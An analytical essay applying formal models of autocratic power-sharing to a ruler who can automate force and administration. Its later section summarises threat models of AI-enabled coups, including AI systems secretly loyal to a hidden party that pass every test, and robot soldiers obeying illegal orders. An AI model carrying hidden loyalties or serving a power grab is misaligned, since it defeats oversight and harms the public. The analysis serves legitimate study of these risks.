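# Dispensable Supporters: Whether Power-Sharing Promises Survive When a Ruler Can Automate Armies, Police and Administration

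## Why a ruler's promises need a threat behind them

An autocracy is a state whose people have no regular opportunity to replace the government by voting. Its ruler, who may be one person or a small group, holds supreme power but cannot exercise it without help. Officers command the troops, police chiefs watch the opposition, officials collect taxes and local notables keep their districts quiet. These people are the ruler's supporters, and together with him they form the ruling coalition. To keep them cooperating, he promises them a share of the spoils, meaning the money, posts and policy favours that come with power. He also promises, openly or tacitly, not to kill or imprison them.

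The standard explanation in formal models of autocracy is that supporters believe a ruler's promises to share power because they can punish him for breaking them. This explanation depends on the ruler needing their work. If machines could fight, police and administer in their place, much of that punishment would do him little harm, and it is unclear what else would make him keep his promises.

### What supporters do and what they get for it

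Egorov and Sonin (2026) write in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of the economic literature, that "no dictator rules alone". Svolik explains in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that dictators rarely control enough resources to hold off the excluded majority by themselves, so they rule with allies such as traditional elites, prominent party members, and the generals in charge of repression.

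Romania in December 1989 is his example of a ruler whose allies stopped helping. Riots had broken out in Timişoara, and Nicolae Ceauşescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn them. The crowd of roughly 100,000 turned on him. He offered higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to clear the square. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force. Within three days the new authorities had arrested him, and after a summary military trial they executed him and his wife.

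Supporters can also remove a ruler themselves. Of the authoritarian leaders who lost office by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, Svolik could establish how 303 fell. Regime insiders removed 205, popular uprisings 32 and foreign powers 16; another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, and assassins killed 20. A ruler who worries about being forced out therefore has most reason to fear insiders. The count leaves out leaders who died naturally, lost a vote or handed power to an heir, so it does not measure how often insiders try to remove a ruler or how often they succeed.

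Rulers reward cooperation in different ways. Cabinet ministers in dictatorships draw large salaries and often get houses, luxury cars, first-class travel and government contracts to hand to relatives, according to *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell 2023), a review of the political science on power-sharing. Lower-ranking officials may get less. Egorov and Sonin cite archival work on how the Soviet state allotted cars, which were prized there, to mid-level officials, and interpret it as evidence that the state was mainly buying loyalty. Rulers can also offer influence over policy. King Hussein of Jordan gave the Muslim Brotherhood some influence over education and religion, and the Brotherhood moved its demands from the streets to the legislature.

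### No court above the ruler

A builder whose client refuses to pay can sue. Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas contrast this with politics, where powerful people can go back on an agreement and no court can hold them to it. Svolik makes the same point one of the two premises of his account of dictatorship, writing that dictatorships "inherently lack an independent authority with the power to enforce agreements" among the main political players. His other premise is that violence is always available and settles conflicts in the last resort.

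Under the first premise, an officer whom the ruler has cheated has nowhere to take his complaint, because the ruler appointed the judge and can dismiss him. Under the second, both men know that a quarrel between them may end in an arrest or a coup, so how far the officer can rely on the ruler's promise depends on who would win. Svolik concludes that the allies' threat to replace the dictator is the only effective deterrent against power grabs at their expense.

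The first premise is somewhat too strong as a description of every autocracy. Meng and colleagues point out that courts in plainly authoritarian regimes do sometimes rule against the executive, and that a ruler who ignores them may lose investment and legitimacy. But those losses come from the reactions of investors and citizens, and the judge still commands no troops.

### One deal, and the same deal every year

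Suppose the spoils come to 100 a year. A revolt breaks out, and the ruler promises his general 30 for putting it down. If the general succeeds, the ruler can pay and keep 70, or refuse and keep 100. If the two men will never deal with each other again, he refuses. The general foresees this and stays in his barracks, so the ruler loses a throne he would gladly have paid 30 to keep. This is the commitment problem, in which people do not believe a promise because its maker will later gain by breaking it and nobody can compel him to keep it.

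Paying in advance only shifts the problem to the ruler, since the general then has his 30 and no reason to fight. *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (Magaloni, 2008) models both sides of this problem as a short game. A potential rival first decides whether to build a conspiracy or work within the regime. The dictator then decides whether to grant him a concession, and the rival finally decides whether to rebel. Magaloni assumes that a rival who has built no conspiracy cannot overthrow the dictator. The dictator therefore gains by withholding the concession and risks nothing, so he withholds it. A rival who expects this has a reason to conspire, because loyalty would earn him nothing.

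A rival who does conspire may become too strong for the dictator to buy off. When he finally decides whether to rebel, he already has the dictator's money and keeps it either way. He therefore rebels if the expected gain exceeds the cost, however much the dictator has paid him.

Things change when the dealings repeat. Let the ruler owe his supporters 30 out of 100 every year. If he keeps the promise, he has 70 a year. If he breaks it, he has 100 this year, but his supporters may now revolt, refuse orders, leave or back a rival. Any of these is a sanction, and together they cut what he can expect in later years to 60 on average. How he weighs the two courses depends on his discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a payoff next year is worth to him today. The two streams are worth:

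- keeping the promise: 70 + 70δ + 70δ² + … = 70/(1 − δ)
- breaking it: 100 + 60δ + 60δ² + … = 100 + 60δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it when 70 ≥ 100 − 40δ, which means δ ≥ 0.75. Breaking it gains the ruler 30 once and loses him 10 in every later year. A ruler with δ = 0.9 keeps the promise, since keeping it is worth 700 and breaking it 640. If δ is 0.5, perhaps because he expects to be dead or deposed soon, the totals are 140 for keeping it and 160 for breaking it, so he breaks it.

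When δ is high enough, the deal is a self-enforcing bargain, which each side keeps because breaking it would leave that side worse off. This works without a judge only because the ruler has something to lose in the future. Without the sanction, he gets 100 every year after breaking his word, against 70 for keeping it, so he does better by breaking it at any δ, however patient he is.

The promise can hold when the 0.75 threshold is met, but it may still fail. Egorov and Sonin mention the folk theorem, a result in game theory that sufficiently forward-looking players in a repeated game can sustain many different outcomes, including bad ones. If each officer expects the others to do nothing when the ruler cheats one of them, nobody acts and the threat is empty. Supporters need a focal point, a visible rule or event that leads many people to expect the same response from one another and so act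 together.

### Sharing spoils and sharing power

In the example, the supporters get 30 and also have the means to defend it. Many real deals provide only the money. Meng and colleagues call a deal power-sharing only if the ruler shares spoils and the deal also reallocates power, so that he loses something by going back on it. A deal that only shares spoils is a pure spoils transfer. They give public-sector jobs for citizens of the Gulf oil monarchies as a clear example. The two kinds of deal can look identical, with the same salaries and houses, until the ruler wants the money back.

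Meng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of enforcement. One of them, institutional enforcement, gives supporters a formal position that the ruler cannot easily undo, such as control over what a legislature votes on, or a court with some standing. Its weakness is what they call a Catch-22. A ruler can easily override weak institutions, so in a country that has only weak ones, supporters have little reason to trust his promise to respect them. Their example is Sudan, where in 2019 the army promised elections within 39 months and no institution could hold it to the date.

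Coercive enforcement gives supporters access to armed force. When a ruler appoints a minister of defence instead of holding the post himself, the minister gets a lucrative office, a say over appointments and direct contact with the officers who command troops. The minister can then threaten a coup if the ruler tries to remove him. Rebels who keep their weapons after a civil war have the same kind of protection.

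Institutional and coercive enforcement are hard to separate in practice, because a council or party congress may matter mainly as a place where supporters learn that the ruler has cheated one of them and agree on a response. Boix and Svolik (2009) found in their model that such institutions help only while the allies' threat of rebellion is credible. Meng, in *Accessing the State*, likewise argues that institutions constrain a leader only if they give other members of the elite access to the state, and so the means to challenge him. If they are right, much of what looks like institutional enforcement depends on the supporters' ability to threaten the ruler.

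Coercive enforcement also frightens the ruler, because a minister who can defend his post with a coup can also launch one when nobody has wronged him. Meng and colleagues conclude that a ruler shares power only under certain conditions. The first is that the other side can credibly threaten to punish him if he does not, either by revolting or by exit, which includes leaving the country, hiding assets and withholding investment. Without such a threat, they see no reason for a calculating ruler to share. A ruler who could automate his officers' work would save their 30 and also be rid of the men best placed to overthrow him.

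### How dispensable is dispensable

Supporters are dispensable when their withdrawal would no longer lower the ruler's chance of staying in power. Few supporters in history have been fully dispensable, so it is more useful to ask how dispensable they are. The example can measure this if the 60 is read as a 60 per cent chance, in each year after the broken promise, that the ruler still holds the full 100. If a ruler who keeps his word is assumed to be safe, the supporters' withdrawal lowers his chance of holding power by 40 percentage points. By the same algebra as before, he will keep a promise only if the share he owes is no larger than δ times that drop.

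With δ at 0.9, supporters can count on at most 36 out of 100 if the drop is 40 points, 18 if it is 20, and 4.5 if it is 5. A promise of 30 fails at every possible δ once the drop is down to 30 points, even though the ruler still has good reason to want the supporters on his side. Smaller promises survive for longer. On this arithmetic, partial automation would worsen the terms for officers and officials well before they disappeared.

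The scale applies to supporters as a body, not to any one of them. Rulers have always been able to replace a particular general. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, notes that an absolute leader who could replace any of his captains at no cost would have no incentive to pay them. But he would be replacing them with other captains, and captains who learn of one another's treatment can refuse together. Svolik counts Stalin and Saddam Hussein among the "established autocrats" who put themselves beyond the reach of a coup, but even Stalin needed policemen to make arrests.

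Automated force means weapons, policing and administrative systems that carry out orders without the consent of many people. It raises the question in a new form because it could replace a ruler's supporters as a group as well as individually. In Bucharest, the sanction that mattered was the army's refusal to obey. A ruler whose patrols, surveillance and tax offices ran without thousands of willing people would have far fewer refusals to fear. This argument applies only to the extent that machines take over this work. How much they can take over, and how soon, is a separate question.

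Promises might still hold in that case, for several reasons. The drop in security may never get close to zero, because rulers may always need someone, if only the people who build, repair and direct the machines. A ruler who cheats his officers may also lose the trust of lenders, foreign allies and future recruits, and so suffer for the breach even though the officers can do nothing. Meng and colleagues allow that people may come to accept rules so thoroughly that following them becomes a norm, though they add that this is very difficult to tell apart from fear of a punishment that never has to be carried out. Finally, the ruler may have values of his own, such as gratitude or a sense of duty, in which case the example is wrong to assume that he would rather have 100 than 70.

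## The case that promises collapse: what the models of power-sharing imply

Boix and Svolik, in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, model allies who can overthrow a ruler and replace him. Myerson models captains who can only refuse to fight for their leader. Both papers concern dictators and kings, and neither discusses machines. Applying them to automated force means raising one quantity in each model, the ruler's own strength, and working out what happens to his promises. Except for one example from Myerson, the numbers below are illustrative calculations from the two papers' formulas. They are not estimates for any real country.

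### Allies who can put someone else in his place

Boix and Svolik treat power as a fixed total, split between a ruler and a large number of notables who matter in their own districts but have little power nationally. The ruler controls a share λ (lambda) and the notables control the rest. To stay in office, he needs a coalition that holds at least a share κ (kappa), which is more than half. If λ exceeds κ, he can govern alone. Otherwise, he recruits notables as allies until his power and theirs add up to κ.

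Suppose κ, the share needed to govern, is 0.6 and the ruler's own share, λ, is 0.2. He recruits allies who hold 0.4 and leaves out notables who hold the other 0.4. A challenger who wants to govern without him also needs 0.6. The excluded notables can supply 0.4, so the challenger must win over allies who hold another 0.2, which is half of the ruler's allies. In general, the challenger needs a fraction (2κ − 1)/(κ − λ) of them. If the ruler's own share rises to 0.3, he keeps fewer allies and the challenger needs two-thirds of them. At 0.4 the challenger needs all of them.

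Once λ exceeds 0.4, all the notables together hold less than 0.6, and nobody can form a government without the ruler. The general threshold is λ = 1 − κ, and Boix and Svolik study only rulers below it. Automated force that answers to the ruler personally raises λ, moving him towards that threshold and perhaps past it.

An ally deciding whether to join a challenger has to guess what the others will do, because a revolt that too few join will fail and the ruler will punish those who took part. Boix and Svolik assume that challengers make their offers in secret, so each ally hears a slightly different version. Under that assumption, an ally changes sides at a single threshold. He joins if the offer is worth more than the fraction of allies the revolt needs, multiplied by the sum of his present pay and the penalty for a failed revolt. Suppose the penalty is worth 2 and the ruler has stopped paying.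 An ally then changes sides for any offer above 1 if half the allies must join, and for any offer above 2 if all of them must.

Machines can also protect the ruler by raising the expected penalty for a failed revolt. If better surveillance let him find every plotter afterward, he would be harder to overthrow even if his soldiers were all human and his share of power had not changed.

### How large a promise a threat can support

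Spoils in this model are worth 1 in a good year and nothing in a crisis, and π (pi) is the chance of a good year. The ruler has promised his allies a total of μβ from the spoils of a good year, where μ = κ − λ is the power they hold and β is the pay for each unit of power. Only the ruler knows what kind of year it is. When the allies are not paid, they cannot tell a crisis from a theft, so they listen to the challenger in both cases. Let φ (phi) be the chance that a revolt then succeeds.

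A ruler who falsely reports a crisis saves μβ this year and runs a risk φ of losing every later year. Solving for the discount factor at which the risk outweighs the saving, Boix and Svolik find that he keeps his word if

δ ≥ μβ / (μβ + φ(π − μβ))

A council, legislature or politburo lets the allies see the accounts. They then revolt only when the ruler has cheated, and he no longer risks his throne in years when he had no money. Ruling honestly becomes more valuable to him, so he has more to lose by cheating. The condition becomes δ ≥ μβ / (μβ + πφ(1 − μβ)).

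Suppose the ruler owes 0.3 and nine years in ten are good.

| Chance that a revolt succeeds (φ) | Lowest δ at which he keeps the promise, no council | Lowest δ, with a council | Largest share he will honour if his δ is 0.9, no council |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Since δ is always below 1, no ruler keeps the promise when φ is 0.

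The council makes almost no difference here because there are few crises to mistake for theft. It does more in a poorer or less stable country. If only six years in ten are good and φ is 0.5, it lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.59. But its effect is multiplied by φ, so it contributes nothing at φ = 0, when allies can see in the accounts exactly how much the ruler is taking from them but cannot hurt him.

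A ruler can sustain larger promises in the right-hand column than in the earlier example, where he owed 30 out of 100. A one-in-ten chance of revolt supports a promise of 43, while a ten-point drop in his security supported only 9. The earlier example treated that drop as a fixed cut in his prospects, but a ruler who cheats every year risks a new revolt every year. At a risk of one in ten, he has only about one chance in three of lasting ten years. If Boix and Svolik's version is closer to the truth, a patient ruler will keep sizeable promises even as his allies grow much weaker, and most of the damage will come late, as the threat of revolt approaches zero.

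After power-sharing breaks down, a ruler below the line at 1 − κ cheats his allies every year, and they stay only until a better challenger appears, so Boix and Svolik predict unstable regimes with frequent changes of leader. A ruler above the line also cheats his allies every year, but he stays in power because no challenger can win.

Boix and Svolik illustrate this with the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's highest decision-making body. They argue that by the purges of 1936–38 Stalin was too powerful for his allies to remove by rebellion. The Politburo's formal rules hardly changed, but he took the key decisions with four to eight people of his choosing in informal, unrecorded meetings. When his health declined and he was often away from Moscow, the others met without him 39 times in 1950, 38 in 1951 and 42 in 1952, and set up committees, agendas and membership rules. The pattern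 fits the claim that a council works only among people who can threaten one another. The case is a weaker guide to automation, because colleagues who cannot act together against a ruler may still be doing work he needs.

### A stronger ruler also owes less

In Boix and Svolik's model, an increase in the ruler's strength can make his promises more or less reliable, although parts of their text suggest that it always makes them less so. They argue that a larger λ makes revolt less likely to succeed and so raises the threshold for δ, but they concede in a footnote that the overall effect is ambiguous. A ruler with more power of his own needs fewer allies, so he owes less in total and is less tempted to break his promises.

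The effect is visible in a numerical example. κ stays at 0.6, the penalty for a failed revolt stays at 2, and nine years in ten are still good. Each unit of allied power earns 0.75, and the challenger's offer is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2.

| Ruler's own share of power (λ) | Fraction of allies a revolt needs | Chance that it succeeds (φ) | Total owed to allies | Lowest δ at which he keeps the promise |
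|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 1 |

Strengthening the ruler makes his promise slightly more believable until his share reaches about 0.3, after which the promise quickly becomes less believable. The early stages of automation might therefore do no harm to the allies who remain. The harm falls on those who drop out of the coalition as the ruler needs fewer allies, and the formula for δ leaves them out because he no longer owes them anything.

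Machines might also lower κ, the share of power that anyone needs to govern, but that would help rebels as well as the ruler. With λ at 0.2, cutting κ from 0.6 to 0.55 reduces the fraction of allies that a revolt needs from 50 to 29 per cent, because a challenger also has less power to assemble. Plotters could also use a police system that takes orders from whoever runs the interior ministry. The case for collapse therefore requires machines that obey the current ruler but would not obey his successor.

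### Allies who can refuse but not replace

With κ at 0.6, a middle range remains in which the ruler's own share is between 0.4 and 0.6. If every ally left him, neither he alone nor all the notables combined would reach the threshold for staying in office.

Boix and Svolik leave this range out of their analysis, and their formula should not be applied to it. In the formula, φ is the chance that a challenger takes over. That chance is zero here because the allies have no candidate of their own, but their refusal might still ruin a ruler who depends on their work.

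An ally whom the ruler has already cheated loses no pay by refusing to serve, but he risks punishment, and no new ruler will reward him afterwards. Refusal is therefore believable if the ruler cannot easily punish it, and much less so if he can. A ruler in the middle range who automated only his internal police might make refusal too dangerous while he still depended on people for everything else.

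### Captains, challengers and a court

Myerson's model fills much of this gap, since his captains need no candidate of their own. A leader rules an island that yields an income R every year. Challengers arrive at random, on average h times a year, and he must defeat each one in battle or lose the island. He discounts the future at a rate d. (Myerson uses δ and λ for these two rates, but those symbols are already used here for the discount factor and the ruler's share of power.) If his captains fight, he wins with probability p.

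The leader has promised his captains a total of B a year for as long as he rules. At a moment of peace, the rest of his reign is worth

(R − B) / (d + h − hp)

The denominator adds the leader's impatience, d, to the yearly risk of defeat, h(1 − p), because both reduce the value of future income. With R = 100, d = 0.05, one challenger every five years (h = 0.2) and a 90% chance of surviving each one (p = 0.9), the denominator is 0.07. A leader who pays out 30 keeps 70, so the position is worth 70/0.07, or 1,000.

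Fighting a battle involves danger and effort, which a captain counts as a loss of c. Myerson shows that he will fight only if his yearly income is at least c(d + h)/p. If c is 10.8, he needs 3 a year, and ten such captains cost 30 a year. His place is then worth 12 to him in peacetime, so a 0.9 chance of keeping it is worth 10.8, just enough to make up for the battle.

The leader does not need his captains between battles, which is most of the time. Myerson explains the leader's peacetime income by imagining two peasants who meet at a ripe field and must avoid a fight over who harvests it. Each follows the leader's ruling because he expects the other to, and the leader can charge for his rulings. The captains' pay is protected because the leader will need them in the next battle.

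One captain's anger may not be enough to stop a leader from cheating him, though. Myerson calls a leader absolute when he deals with each captain separately and nobody learns how he treats the others. Such a leader can stop paying some of them and lose only their support. If the captains gather at a court, a cheated man can complain there, and the others can take even his unexplained absence as a warning. Once a captain complains, they all stop trusting the leader. None of them expects to be paid again, so none will fight. The leader then has no reason to pay them, so their expectation proves correct.

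The complaint is believable because a captain in good standing would lose a place worth 12 by making a false one, while a cheated captain has nothing left to lose.

Under distrust, the leader receives the full 100 until the next challenger arrives and beats him, which is worth R/(d + h), or 400. He keeps his promise if (100 − B)/0.07 is at least 400, so the largest promise B he will honour is 72. The general limit in Myerson's paper is a fraction ph/(d + h) of income.

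This is what Myerson calls a weak court, whose members can withhold support but cannot produce a challenger. He thinks it is more realistic that a general loss of confidence would immediately trigger a challenge. In that case the court is strong, and a leader who loses its trust is left with nothing.

His own example shows why competition favours strong courts. Income is 90, a battle costs a captain 5, and d and h are as before. Two equally matched rivals each end up with 30 captains paid 2.5 each, so supporters take 75 of the 90. A leader with only a weak court could never recruit against such a rival, because captains would know that cheating them was worth 360 to him, while paying them was worth at most 109, however many he had. The example with p = 0.9 therefore describes an incumbent whose rivals are much weaker than he is.

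### A ruler who can win some battles alone

Myerson gives a leader without captains no chance of winning. Automated force would give him one. Call it q. After he breaks his promise he no longer falls to the first challenger, and his reign is worth R/(d + h − hq). With a weak court, the promise holds if

(R − B)/(d + h − hp) ≥ R/(d + h − hq)

Rearranging gives the largest promise he will honour, Rh(p − q)/(d + h − hq). It depends on p − q, the difference the captains make to his chance of winning, and is zero when they make none. With a strong court, breaking the promise brings an immediate battle, which he now wins with probability q.

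| Chance of winning without captains (q) | Years he can expect to rule after cheating a weak court | Most he will honour, weak court | Most he will honour, strong court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 72 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 53 | 77 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 30 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0 | 10 |

The ten captains will not fight for less than 30 in total. With a weak court, the bargain therefore breaks once q passes 0.75. At that point the captains would still raise the ruler's chance of winning each battle from 75 to 90 per cent and lengthen his expected reign from 20 years to 50, but he would rather keep the money.

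The ruler may go without captains because he no longer wants them or because he cannot convince them that he will keep his promise. On the eve of a battle, having ten captains at 30 a year makes his position worth 900, and fighting alone is worth less than that until q reaches about 0.80. So for q between 0.75 and 0.80 he wants to hire them, and they would gladly serve for 30 a year if they trusted him, but the deal fails because everyone knows he will break his promise once the battle is over. This is a commitment problem in the strict sense, and Myerson considers pay in advance as a partial remedy. Above 0.80 he would not hire them at 30 even if they trusted him completely, because they cost more than they add.

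In this example, broken trust explains only a small part of the collapse, and redundancy explains the rest. This is little comfort to a captain deciding whether to help build the machines, but it does affect what could save him. A better court can repair distrust but not redundancy. Here a strong court would hold the ruler to the 30 until q reached about 0.83, slightly past the point where he would stop hiring new captains.

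Promises can collapse much sooner where supporters are expensive. In Myerson's example of evenly matched rivals, the leader pays out 75 of his 90 and wins half his battles. If his rivals still had 30 captains each, he would do better without captains as soon as he could win one battle in eight on his own. His existing captains, with a strong court behind them, could make him keep paying them until he could win a little over one in five. Even a mediocre machine army is therefore already tempting in the regimes that have promised their supporters most.

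### What a fixed p leaves out

These calculations keep p fixed while q rises, which is probably wrong, because machines that help a ruler fight alone would also help him fight alongside captains. If p rose to 0.98 while q stood at 0.75, a weak court could hold him to 46 instead of 30. In the extreme case, where captains and machines together never lose, the bargain survives until q is about 0.91. The bargain lasts longer in these cases, but it still collapses as q approaches 1, because p cannot exceed 1 and the gap between them closes.

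Rivals may buy machines too. A ruler's q measures his chance against a particular opponent, and an opponent with the same weapons would bring it back towards one half. At q = 0.5 and p = 0.9, he will honour a promise of 53. Captains who join the challenger or know how to disable the machines lower q further. The case for collapse is strongest when one ruler has automated force and no potential challenger does.

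Machines might also lower h, the rate of challenges, by catching conspirators before they become challengers. Even with q at zero, the most a weak court can secure falls from 72 to 45 if challenges come every 20 years instead of every five, and to 15 if they come once a century. But the minimum needed for all ten captains also falls, from 30 to 12 and then to about 7, because captains who seldom fight need less pay. On these numbers the bargain breaks only when challenges come less often than about once in 250 years. Better policing at home would therefore make supporters poorer, but the ruler would need better weapons to do without them.

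Myerson's model explicitly assumes that every regime eventually meets a challenge it can survive only through the "active voluntary efforts" of its captains, and this is why absolute rule is weak in the model. He treats tyrants who abused their own courtiers, such as Ivan the Terrible and Stalin, as exceptions that required a mistake by their early supporters, since nobody would knowingly help such a man to power. Automation weakens this argument mainly for rulers who have already recruited their supporters when the machines arrive. A newcomer without machines still has to recruit people who can foresee how he will treat them.

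### Leaving as a punishment

Meng and colleagues' first condition for power-sharing is a credible threat of revolt or exit, which they call challenger credibility. Their "challenger" is anyone able to threaten the ruler, including members of his own coalition.

Two African presidents illustrate how the threat of revolt affects power-sharing. Ahmadou Ahidjo of Cameroon came to office without broad support, and rivals could have deposed him, so he had to share power. Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire came to office as the leader of a mass independence movement, and no rival posed much of a threat, so he could govern without constraints. A ruler who acquired automated force would move from Ahidjo's position towards Houphouët-Boigny's without needing his popularity.

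Exit gives people a different source of leverage, the ability to withhold their wealth or labor. Medieval monarchs granted town charters and seats in parliament to merchants whose wealth was easy to hide. English companies and the Crown conceded elected assemblies in the American colonies because settlers who feared exploitative governors would not have invested in their farms or might not have crossed the ocean. A study that Meng and colleagues cite found that the rule of law is better enforced in Chinese regions where foreign investors, who can take their money elsewhere, predominate.

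None of these people needed an army, so automating the army would not have weakened them. They were protected because they could take away something the ruler wanted. A police chief whose work a machine can do lacks that protection, because the ruler loses nothing when he leaves. If force and administration are automated first, engineers and investors would keep a hold over the ruler that officers and tax collectors had lost, until machines could replace what engineers and investors contribute as well.

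Power-sharing has two further conditions. After receiving a share of power, the challenger must be willing not to use it against the ruler, and the ruler must be willing to accept the constraints and the lost income. Either condition can fail even when challenger credibility holds. A minister with soldiers may be too dangerous to appoint, and a ruler may prefer a few rich years followed by overthrow to a long, secure reign on a small income.

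Automation pushes these conditions in different directions. If a ruler's safety no longer depended on his minister of defence, he could give the post to a rival he would previously have kept out, because the rival could do less with it. Over some range, then, weaker supporters might obtain high office more easily, but the office would increasingly be a spoils transfer.

### What follows strictly, and from which assumptions

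When φ is 0, or when q has caught up with p and the captains cannot start a battle themselves, the supporters' response has no effect on the ruler's future. If he also loses nothing when they leave, every unit he pays them is a loss to him, however patient he is and whether or not there is a council. Without a sanction, a promise to give up something he values cannot be self-enforcing, and supporters who understand their position will not believe it. This result is proved within the models, so any disagreement has to be about whether its conditions will ever hold.

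The result doesn't apply to promises the ruler would want to keep anyway, and it doesn't imply that he will harm his former supporters. In both models a cheated supporter loses his pay, and only those who join a failed revolt are punished. Whether a ruler would also imprison or kill people he no longer needed depends on whether he still feared them, and neither paper addresses that.

In both models, the ruler cares only about his own spoils. Boix and Svolik give him whatever remains after his allies' share, Myerson lets him spend the remainder on himself, and Meng and colleagues assume that dictators maximise their lifetime income from office. But even a selfish ruler may value office for more than the money, since deposed rulers often die. Suppose that being in office is worth another 100 a year to him. With q at 0.75, a weak court could then hold him to 60 instead of 30, and the bargain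 with ten captains would last until q was about 0.84. A frightened ruler therefore keeps his promises for longer, though he too stops when captains no longer make him safer. The formulas have no term for a ruler who wants his supporters to prosper for their own sake.

The other large assumption is that nobody else reacts when the ruler breaks a promise. In Boix and Svolik's model, the ruler replaces rebellious allies with new ones from the general pool of notables, and the allies respond only to what happens in the current year. In Myerson's, captains may ignore the mistreatment of people they regard as outsiders, and nobody beyond the court reacts when the leader cheats a captain. The models therefore leave out the lenders and foreign allies who might also punish him.

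Suppose q and p are both 0.9, so that the captains are worthless in battle, and the ruler owes them 30 a year. To make him keep his word, outsiders would have to take at least 30 a year from him, the whole value of the promise, if the penalty lasted as long as he ruled. If they stopped after ten years, they would have to take about 60 a year. If they stopped after five, even taking his entire income would not quite be enough.

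## The case that AI would make supporters dispensable

In Boix and Svolik's model and in Myerson's, the modeller can raise the ruler's own strength at will, but neither model explains how a ruler could gain enough of it to do without other people. Since 2016, writers on autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that a ruler could do so because machines would take over the work that now gives officers, police chiefs and officials their hold over him.

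### Weapons that need no payment

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and several co-authors developed selectorate theory from the 1990s. It defines the selectorate as everyone with some say in who leads, and the winning coalition as the members whose support the leader needs to stay in office. If the coalition is small, the leader can keep its support most cheaply with private rewards such as posts and contracts. A leader who needs millions of votes does better to spend on roads and schools.

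The theory also explains why a small coalition may settle for less than it could demand. Suppose a ruler needs 100 backers from a selectorate of 1,000. If a backer helps a challenger take office and the new ruler picks his coalition at random, the backer has a one in ten chance of a place in it. If machines cut the number of backers a ruler needs to 20, that chance falls to one in fifty. The remaining backers would risk more by changing sides, so the ruler could keep more of the spoils. Each of the 20 might still earn more than before, because fewer people would share what he paid out.

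Heather Roff, who studies autonomous weapons, asked in a March 2016 post on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva what would happen if a ruler could cheaply oppress his coalition instead of paying it. Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision each time. Roff expected them to spread through open sales or the black market, even to states that cannot develop them, and thought authoritarian governments would want them mainly for use at home. Linked to systems that track people's movements, faces and social media, such weapons could do the work of a large police force or militia without needing rents, the income and favours that buy a supporter's loyalty.

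Roff adds that the ruler might also frighten members of the coalition into supporting him. This extends the argument well beyond the police. A provincial notable may do nothing a machine could take over, but he would still lose his share if the ruler could easily threaten him.

Roff considers two objections. The first is that rulers need large bureaucracies, and the people in them want something in return. She agrees that this has been true of nearly every regime so far, but replies that those regimes relied on people to terrorise the population, and people are corruptible and fickle. Her reply addresses enforcers but not administrators, such as tax officials. The second objection is that terror rarely works for long, because people eventually rise up. She concedes that they may, and says the outcome would depend on the regime's resources, foreign aid and technology. The post is short and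 offers no cases or data.

A reader's comment under the post describes a version that needs less advanced technology, in which people supervise riot-control robots remotely. There would be fewer operators than the police they replaced, digital records would make them easier to monitor, and a few armed loyalists could manage many unarmed operators in a handful of buildings. Suppose 250 operators replace 5,000 riot police. The ruler has far fewer people to satisfy and can watch them all. But when one operator refuses, he loses as much force as if 20 policemen had refused, so he has good reason to pay the 250 well.

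### An AI workforce loyal to one person

By 2025 the argument had expanded from weapons to whole workforces. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set it out in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research institute Forethought that April. They assume AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, public administration, persuasion and cyber attack, and that can control robots able to replace human soldiers. They say this is far beyond the AI of their day and note wide disagreement about whether and when it will arrive, though many researchers and industry leaders think five or ten years is plausible.

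On that assumption, a ruler would not run short of staff. One AI system could work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 1,800 for an average American worker. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies. The estimate is rough, and it assumes that each copy uses computing power as efficiently as a human brain.

The argument depends more on loyalty than on numbers. A ruler has to earn and keep an officer's loyalty, whereas the people who train an AI system can decide whose instructions it follows. Davidson and his co-authors expect developers to face pressure to build systems that follow the law and ethical norms, especially for armies and governments, so they do not expect machines to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default.

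They give several reasons why that pressure might fail. Leaders have an immediate interest in obedient systems, whether or not they plan to seize power. It is hard to specify what a machine should do when two authorities disagree about what the law requires. A crisis may also rush the decision. In one of their scenarios, officials facing a rival power buy robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority. The robots then obey some of his illegal orders.

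An autocrat would probably meet less resistance, because much of the scrutiny that Davidson and his co-authors count on comes from courts, legislatures and the press, which in an autocracy are weak or answer to the ruler.

The ruler might still have trouble knowing whom his machines were built to serve. Forethought also warns that a company executive or a foreign adversary could build systems that pass every test but are secretly loyal to someone else. If one developer's AI had designed most of an army's weapons, a shared flaw might let an attacker take over many of them at once. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) claims that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, partly because AI agents lack the sense of loyalty, sacrifice and honour on which such states depend. A ruler who doubted his machines would have a reason to keep some officers, if only to guard against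 the machines' builders.

### What soldiers, police and officials can refuse

Supporters hold different sanctions depending on the work they do.

| Work | What people do for the ruler | How they can punish him | What replacing them would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | Deter rivals, put down revolts, guard the capital | Mutiny, refuse to fire, stay in barracks, join a coup | The troops an officer needs behind him before he can threaten anyone |
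| Police | Watch opponents, make arrests, clear crowds | Refuse to fire, warn suspects, look away, leak | The people who decide, case by case, how harshly to act |
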